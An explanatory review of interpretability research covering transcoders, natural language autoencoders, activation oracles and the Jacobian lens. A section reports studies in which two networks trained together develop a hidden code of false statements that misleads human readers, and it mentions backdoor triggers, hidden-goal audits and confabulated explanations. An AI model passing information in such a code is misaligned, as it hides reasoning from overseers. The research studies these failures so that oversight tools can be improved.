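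The transcoder scored higher than the SAE at every sparsity setting Korznikov and colleagues tried, with scores of 0.56–0.72 compared with 0.37–0.47. They suggest that an SAE can use any set of directions that rebuilds the output, whereas a transcoder must also respond correctly to the input. Rarely active neurons may explain part of the mismatch, since they count fully towards the average similarity but hardly affect the error. The model is also tiny, so the scores may not carry over to large models. Even so, this is strong evidence that a low error doesn't prove a tool has found the right units.

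Other common tests can miss the problem too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of their parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also did about as well at detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and at making targeted edits to what the model recalls (0.73 against 0.72). Some of the restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal, so their scores are weaker evidence of a problem. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random start, but such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that start.

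The neurons of an ordinary model can also serve as a point of comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a transcoder's Jacobian with the real MLP's, much as Olah had proposed. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The features described earlier that nearly copy single neurons scored just as high on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

The neuron copies also matter to the model's behaviour. Removing the contributions of the copies involved in arithmetic reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The other features may describe patterns in the data more than steps in the computation. In one type of transcoder, training had moved many of these features surprisingly little from their random starting directions.

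It is too early to dismiss these features, though. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the pair in 76% of cases, while the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did. A real feature spread thinly over many neurons might also score badly on the Jacobian test, because the MLP's Jacobian mixes it with everything else those neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model actually represents the features that don't match neurons.

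### Correct pieces of an unseen curve

Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. An explanation can describe real steps but divide them into so many pieces that a reader misses what they have in common. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to work out how many characters are on the line. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needs ten more, so the model starts a new line.

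The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and usually two are active at once. The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten features rebuilt this curve well, with slight kinks. By the usual measures, the features are a good summary, and each one gives correct information about the count.

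The curve makes the next step easier to understand. To detect the end of a line, an attention head compares the character count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. The head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It then attends to the previous line break whenever the current line is nearly full. The same rotation works for every line width. Several heads use slightly different rotations, which together give a precise estimate of the space left.

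When described in terms of features, the same rotation becomes a long list of interactions, such as one between "35–50 characters so far" and "the previous line had 40–60 characters". Every item may be accurate, but a reader would have to compare many of them to notice that they describe one operation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra effort a "complexity tax".

However, the team wouldn't have found the curve without the features. They had started with simple probes and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model was tracking. Although the model stores the character count along a curve, a linear probe can predict it very accurately (R² = 0.985), which might suggest a straight line. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the team tested them on text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting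 Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

The division into pieces may partly reflect the network itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that seven of the eight clearest features of this kind in Gemma 3 4B followed the activity of a single neuron. If the division does partly reflect the network, the curve and the pieces are both accurate descriptions, and the curve is easier to reason with.

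### How to catch the wrong steps

The most direct way to check a supposed step is to change it in the real model. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that encodes the character count with its average for a different count. This changed whether the model started a new line, as it should if their account is right. When they removed that six-dimensional part, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break.

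The paper with the Boolean example proposes testing cross-layer transcoders by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers only strengthen the same feature, but break if the later layer needs the earlier one's result. If it breaks, a diagram that shows a single step is wrong. A layer with clearly active neurons but no active transcoder features is a good place to try this.

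The result of an intervention can depend on the inputs. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix-shaped representation of the character count had little effect at line widths within the usual range but increased the error as lines got wider. Someone who tested only the usual widths might have concluded that the model didn't use the helix.

Unusual inputs can also test an explanation without changing the model. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. They guessed that inserting these characters into ordinary prose would throw off the count, and it did disrupt the predicted line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption were mostly code-related. Many of these also disrupted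 the counting heads' attention. This is fairly convincing support for their account, because the account led them to a mistake they would have been unlikely to find by chance.

Comparing two tools takes less work, and a disagreement like the one over the MIT License helps researchers decide what to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, since tools trained with similar sparsity penalties may make the same mistakes. A disagreement also doesn't show which tool is right, so researchers have to test the model itself. In the licence case, they reversed the verb-list features that only the ordinary transcoders had found, and Gemma 2 2B predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model couldn't have memorized. These results favour the ordinary transcoders' explanation, although reversing a feature is a more drastic change than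 removing it.

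## How much of an activation can be put into words?

A few hundred words of text can carry enough information to reconstruct 60–80% of the variance in a language model's activations, but most of the claims in that text may be false. In one experiment, texts in which 99.3% of the claims were implausible worked almost as well for reconstruction as normal texts. A description can therefore be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true, just as a transcoder can match a layer's output while showing the wrong steps.

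### From an activation to text and back

Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one by making two copies of the model they want to study, the target model. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into an activation.

The researchers take the activation h from a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the target model in most of their work, and rescale it to length 1. They prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector, and replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

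The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the text inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and offset then convert the reconstructor's activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers gave both copies a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude received only the passages, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the target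 model might represent. After the warm start, the NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

The main stage of training doesn't use the summaries. The verbalizer writes a description z of each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it, and the verbalizer receives a reward based on the error:

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that earn high rewards, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing style close to that of the warm start. Each doubling of training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount, and it reached 0.6–0.8 for the three Claude models studied. Training takes a lot of computing power. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

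The descriptions must be shorter than 500 tokens, and the team trained on activations from longer passages, so the verbalizer can't get a high reward by copying everything the target model has read. It does sometimes quote parts of the passage.

Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method and published it in March 2026, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. His version also had a verbalizer, a reconstructor and a warm start, but the warm start used nearby-token prediction and questions about activations instead of summaries by Claude.

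### What the score covers

An FVE of 0.6–0.8 is in the same range as that of some SAEs. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, explained at least 65% of the variance. The figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and layers, and because the activations are rescaled, so the text only has to convey their direction.

A higher FVE also doesn't always mean a more informative text. Of the three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training, but it did best on four of five tests of whether a grader could use the text to recover facts the activation likely contained. This comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways. Within each training run, scores on these tests rose with FVE, but some of the gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

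It's unclear what the unexplained 20–40% contains. Some of it may be information that can be put into words, but not in 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say some information might be impossible to verbalize at all. For instance, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to state the trigger, even when other techniques can detect it. But an NLA might be able to use information that linear tools such as SAEs miss.

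The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can also make inferences of its own and add things that were never in the activation. Nobody can trace a particular statement in its text back to a particular part of the activation. An SAE's decoder only adds up fixed directions, so it can't add inferences of its own.

Verbalizers sometimes work on directions that no passage of text produced. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed the directions of individual SAE latents into a verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B. Some of the descriptions matched the text that most activated the latent. They stress that this was an informal test and that they don't know why it works.

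### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in words. Researchers train it on activations for which they know the answers. *Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that these models can recover information that a target model learned in fine-tuning and that isn't in the prompt. For example, Anthropic used one to find the secret word in a model trained to give hints about the word without ever stating it. A researcher can ask an oracle about a specific property that an NLA might not mention, but the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes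 came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which the paper calls text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by ten percentage points in either direction.

### Is the text a hidden code?

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, such as one in which the order of the paragraphs carries information. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

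To look for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow over training. This is good evidence that little of the information depends on exact wording or order. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but these changes also remove information that a person could have read.

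However, these tests would miss a code made of false statements. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Sarah" whenever the passage is about Alice, and the reconstructor has learned that "Sarah" means Alice. Paraphrasing or translating the description keeps the name, so the FVE hardly changes, but the description would mislead people who read it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. He generated short stories from a fixed template, so he knew which facts each one contained. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false details in the descriptions. When he gave the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had never been trained with that verbalizer, the share of coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details continued to matter. The false details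 were therefore a code that the two networks had developed by training together.

In a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims that he changed one at a time. This is a lower bound, because a control test succeeded only 28% of the time at detecting a topic that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the whole description lowered the score only a little, but masking the content words made it collapse. He concludes that the score depends mostly on the overall topic, and that many of the specific facts are missing from the activation itself.

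### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the passage the target model had read. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) give the results as follows:

| Type of claim | Share supported by the passage |
|---|---|
| Themes, such as "Korean historical records" | 64% |
| Named people, places and things | 28% |
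| Specific details, such as quotations | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a well-known set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The team therefore recommends looking for themes and repeated claims in NLA text rather than relying on any single claim.

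They hoped the reconstructor could help identify false claims. When they deleted individual claims, removing a true one increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, on average. But removing a false claim related to the passage also increased the error more than removing an unrelated false claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstructor is responding to how close a claim is to the passage, and that removing true claims increases the error more only because they tend to be closest. The pattern fits that interpretation, and it was also too noisy on individual passages to be much use for checking a particular claim.

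The published NLAs for open models are less accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four of them, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The passage contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. For example, given a passage stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, the verbalizer for Qwen gave three different names as his real name, all wrong.

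The checker is given only the passage, so it might mark a correct claim about what the model was going to write next as unsupported. Researchers can check only the claims about the passage. Nobody knows how often claims about the model's own processing are wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect the same error rate as for claims about the passage.

Studies also disagree on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose in all three. An index that combined this share with the number of writing errors correlated with FVE at 0.78–0.96. Anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with FVE, so this doesn't show that better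 reconstruction requires more false claims. But both studies suggest that rewarding reconstruction doesn't make the text more truthful.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model writes the second line, the NLA's description mentions a rabbit as the likely ending.

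The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited version into activations, and they took the difference between the two, Δ. They then added it to the model's real activation at the line break, with an adjustable strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text changed nothing in Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that the model plans rhymes, so the result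 in Opus 4.6 may have been weaker because the researchers chose the wrong layer. The plan may also have been spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly.

The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the intervention may only have made that word more likely instead of changing a plan. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed the description so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded" and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random steering vector. The edit contained no numbers, so it couldn't have worked simply by making a particular number more likely.

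The team takes this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice but point out that steering would have had the same effect if the activation only represented the instructions in the prompt. The model's behaviour in this test was also brittle, and it apparently didn't occur with the public version of the model. The rabbit experiment is probably better evidence that NLA text can pick out something the model uses, although it succeeded only half the time.

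### Starting from false explanations

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries used for its warm start. They used Anthropic's published code and the model Qwen2.5-7B, and did the work in the summer of 2026 at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the run. They also had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage. The reward should have this effect, because a sentence repeated in every description takes up space and carries no information about the particular activation.

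False statements can carry such information if they vary with the passage. For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner therefore asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was related to the passage but false. For instance, Claude traced a type of Latin American textile art to fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. They trained one NLA from these summaries and one from normal summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in their descriptions of 1,000 new passages:

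| Warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims at the start of reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Here, "plausible" means true of the passage. Zhang and Turner avoid the word "true" because they can't check the claims against the model's computation. The false start barely worsened the NLA's reconstruction, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made this NLA's claims very slightly more plausible, but made the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

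They propose two explanations. The first is that a few true statements are enough. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the passage's last word or fragment correctly, and the NLA learned to do the same. An activation depends heavily on the token it belongs to, so quoting that token correctly may account for much of the score. The last paragraph of an NLA description is usually about this token, and earlier work had found that removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly affected it. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of each normal summary, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 even though they trained it for fewer steps.

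The second is that the false claims are informative. Claude may make different false claims about a passage on cooking than about one on medieval history, and the reconstructor can learn which claims go with which kind of passage. The relation might be obvious, such as a shared theme, or too subtle for a person to notice.

The result for the last paragraph makes the first explanation likely, but it doesn't rule out the second, and both may be true. Dingeto's method could help distinguish them. If a reconstructor trained only on true descriptions could also rebuild activations from the false ones, a few true statements would probably be enough for reconstruction. If it failed, the two networks must be relying on a shared convention.

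The experiment shows that an NLA can have a high FVE even when almost none of its claims are true. It doesn't show that 99% of what a Claude NLA produces is false, or that a large model would tolerate a false start equally well. Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. Even their normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, although the Claude NLA had a lower FVE of 0.61.

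### What a reader learns from the text

FVE measures how much of an activation the reconstructor can rebuild from the text, not how much a person correctly learns by reading it. The reconstructor has two advantages over a person. It was trained together with the verbalizer, so it can learn what the verbalizer's mistakes usually mean. It can also use the text whether the text describes the model's processing or only the passage the model has read.

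The second advantage matters because the passage fully determines the activation, so a complete copy of the passage would in principle allow a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything about the model. Zhang and Turner's reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.61 on Claude's normal summaries, which Claude had written without seeing any activations. In a quick follow-up, a reconstructor that received the exact last 64 tokens of the passage reached 0.81, higher than their finished NLA's 0.70. So an FVE of 0.7 doesn't imply that the text reveals anything about the model beyond what the model has just read.

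Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and explaining it. In their example, the first half of a description says that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half says that the model is choosing to soften bad news. If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, the second half could be false or missing without affecting the score, even though it is what a person investigating the model wants to know.

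They suggest testing such claims by editing the explanatory part of a description and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that part. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This seems like a sensible minimum standard, although testing every claim this way would take a lot of resources.

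Lek and colleagues measured more directly what a reader can learn from an NLA's description. They gave a language model only the description and asked it questions about the original passage, such as what its topic or tense was and whether it named a certain person. Using descriptions from the four published NLAs, the model answered 79–86% of these questions correctly and picked the passage's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. Over three-quarters of the claims from these same NLAs were unsupported or contradicted, so a reader can evidently learn a lot about a passage's general content even when most of the description's specifics are wrong.

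Some of this information goes beyond the topic. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but different answers to "Who lent the book?" Lek and colleagues measured how much more likely the reader was to answer such questions correctly when given the right description rather than one from the other passage. This difference grew during training in all the models they tested, so the descriptions came to carry more specific information even as their claims became less reliable.

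But a person investigating a model usually has the passage already. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLA text adds anything to it. They collected unexpected behaviours in ordinary conversations and measured which changes to the prompt made each behaviour more or less common. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A good explanation of the error should help someone predict the effect of renaming the parameters.

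An AI agent read each conversation and estimated whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either target model, and this result held across several agents and many settings. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but about as often they misled the agent or left out what mattered.

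The NLA descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. This may be a limit of the method, since an NLA describes one activation at a time and a cause is a relation between several. The result applies only to everyday behaviours and to tools that read activations without changing them. NLAs have done better in audits of models with deliberately hidden goals, which a later section covers.

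All the readers in these tests were language models. A person might be better at ignoring implausible details, or more easily persuaded by fluent text.

### Can training make the text more truthful?

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. The reconstructor has to make a single guess, so the best it can do is to aim for the average of all the activations that fit the text. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly rules out north and south is informative. But east and west average to zero, so no single guess gets any better. For activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

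2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the text. In this example, μ is zero and the error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise with the help of the text. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that rules out north now improves the guess. They compared this with standard training on three models:

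| Target model | Reader's accuracy, standard | Reader's accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The reader learned about as much as before from text with fewer bad claims, which shows that text can be informative without the highest rates of confabulation. But most claims still failed the check, and the new reward doesn't test for truth either. The argument about averages doesn't explain why the text should become more accurate, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training set-ups may have contributed to the improvement.

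Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train a model to rebuild the original passage from the activation and have a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best existing method. Errors are easy to spot because a person can compare the rebuilt passage with the original. But the method aims to recover what the model being studied has read, and reveals little about what that model is doing with it.

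Dingeto changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. During training, he adds small linear classifiers that reward the model for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On his artificial stories, new verbalizers then produced these facts correctly almost every time, and the false codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, verbalizers produced the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time, but almost never did so without the extra training. A separate linear probe could read the same content from the activations and was good at distinguishing the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones. But developers have to choose the content before they train the model, whereas the main attraction of an NLA is that it can reveal content nobody thought to look for.

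## How much of a model's processing can the model itself report?

A language model seems able to put only a small part of its activations into words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part accounts for at most 10% of their variance. Yet when researchers removed it, the model failed at almost every problem that required an unspoken intermediate step, though it kept most of its ability to predict ordinary text.

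These results come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which a team at Anthropic published in July 2026. The team looked for directions in a model's activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word. An NLA, by contrast, trains a second model to describe the first one's activations.

### The Jacobian lens

Suppose you change one middle-layer activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final activation at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian, which Olah used to compare a transcoder with a real layer, is here the table of these effects. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages many of these tables:

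J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the team computes

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

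W is the fixed matrix the model uses to score tokens after its last layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In effect, the single matrix J replaces all the layers after the chosen one. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The averaging separates what a concept means from how the model uses it in one passage. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a stronger "spider" signal makes the answer "8" more likely. Over many other passages, the same signal mostly makes the model more likely to say "spider", so the J-lens should show that word.

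Two older methods also turn activations into lists of tokens. The logit lens applies W directly to a middle-layer activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates, and its lists are often unreadable in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the list matches the model's final prediction, which makes it show the final answer early. On one prompt whose answer was "red", it showed "red" from about a third of the way through the model, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

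The team compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known concept absent from both the prompt and the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six. It beat the other two even when the team averaged over only ten passages, so building it takes little compute.

### From word directions to J-space

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in activation space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so if researchers could use as many of these directions as they liked, with positive or negative weights, they could typically rebuild any activation exactly. The team therefore allows only a few directions and only positive weights:

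h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

The v's are word directions, and J-space is the set of vectors that such a sum can produce. An activation's J-space component is the vector in J-space closest to the activation. In practice, a search algorithm finds a good approximation. The sum resembles an SAE's reconstruction, except that every direction has a word attached and there is no dictionary of features to train.

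The limit k on the number of word directions is a choice, so the team looked for a natural value by adding directions one at a time until the next one improved the copy less than a random direction would. The median stopping point was about 25 directions in layers roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, and near zero in the first third.

Twenty-five directions amount to fewer than 25 separate thoughts, because several can relate to the same word. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once, even counting words that appeared at any layer in the band. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

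With k set to the median, the word directions explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than a random set of the same size. The team also measured individual concepts by asking the model to "Tell me about" a concept, recording the activation just before the model replied, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of the resulting vector, built from 16 word directions, held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

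Similarly, about 15% of SAE features were closely aligned with a few word directions at the layer where this share was highest, not counting features that simply trigger the next token. Many of the others do bookkeeping, such as tracking the loop variable in a countdown loop or marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

### Swapping the small part and the large part

To find out what each part does, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they swapped the chosen item for another from the same category that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. They did this with the J-space component of the concept vectors, with the remaining 93%, and with the plain word directions. They counted a trial as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers.

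A second test used 90 prompts with an unspoken step, like the one about the spider. The researchers replaced the intermediate concept, such as "spider" with "ant", and counted the swap as a success only if the model's top answer changed to match, from 8 legs to 6. They represented each intermediate concept by an average activation over prompts that implied it, and 10–15% of this vector's variance typically lay in J-space.

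| What the team exchanged | New item reported | Answer to two-step prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. When the researchers swapped the large part, later layers could still compute the new concept and write it into J-space. When they blocked this by holding the relevant word directions at their original values, the swap had almost no effect on the answer.

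The first test is partly circular, because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing those directions should change those words. The team also rescaled all the changes in that test to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the test measures how strongly each part acts for its size and exaggerates the effect of the J-space part at its natural size. The two-step test is better evidence, because the definition of the J-lens doesn't require the model to compute with these directions.

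A related experiment tested whether the model could report a concept it was not about to say. The team told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for a single word, such as "lightning", over the user's message. In most trials the model named the right concept at the appropriate point in its answer, without saying the word earlier. Adding the large part of a concept vector produced few such reports, even at several times the strength, so the rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

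The model's weights seem to give this small component priority, which would explain why it matters so much. In the middle band of layers, the next MLP amplifies word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. A few attention heads also specialize in copying word directions from one position to another. Switching off the 1% of heads in this band that copy these directions most clearly reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted concept from 54% to 9%. The model's top choice for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when random heads were switched off.

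### Removing J-space

The team then removed J-space content more broadly by deleting the ten strongest word directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning, not just stop it from saying the answer.

In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step prompts fell almost to zero. On ordinary documents, the model's predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they changed, they remained fluent but no longer reflected something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name.

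In tests on 14 tasks, the model lost little or none of its ability to judge sentiment and grammar, answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and extract answers from a passage. It did much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, simple ciphers and sonnets, falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of this difference may arise because long answers give errors more chances to build up. But that can't explain the failures on two-step prompts, which need only a short answer.

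Math word problems show the same pattern. The model coped much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The team suggests that the written working can replace what the model would otherwise have to hold in J-space.

### Information the model uses without reporting it

The model also uses the rest of the activation, and some of that content can enter J-space when a task requires it. Line breaking is the best example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described earlier, keeps a count of the characters on the current line. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with a fixed line width and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping any counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

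When the researchers then asked how long the lines were, numbers now appeared in the J-lens and the model answered "46". The same exchange changed this answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the model said "F", and the exchange changed this to "S".

The share of variance in J-space therefore describes only what is in a reportable form at one moment, for one task. A low share doesn't mean that the model could never report the rest. The line length, for example, appeared in J-space once somebody asked about it. Nobody knows how much a model could report if researchers asked the right questions.

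Information can also be present in J-space without affecting the task. While Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish text, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens output whatever the task. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same replacement. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the J-lens output might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model was using it to choose its next words.

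### Share of variance and share of function

J-space is the clearest known case where a small share of the variance accounts for a large share of a function. A large share of the variance can also contribute very little. As described earlier, Braun and colleagues found that altering the highest-variance direction had almost no effect, and the 93% of a concept vector outside J-space contributed almost nothing to the model's choice of which sport to name.

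The mathematics of the lens gives no reason to expect the two shares to agree. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which J passes on a direction v is the product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = (average effect of v) × (consistency over later positions) × (consistency across contexts)

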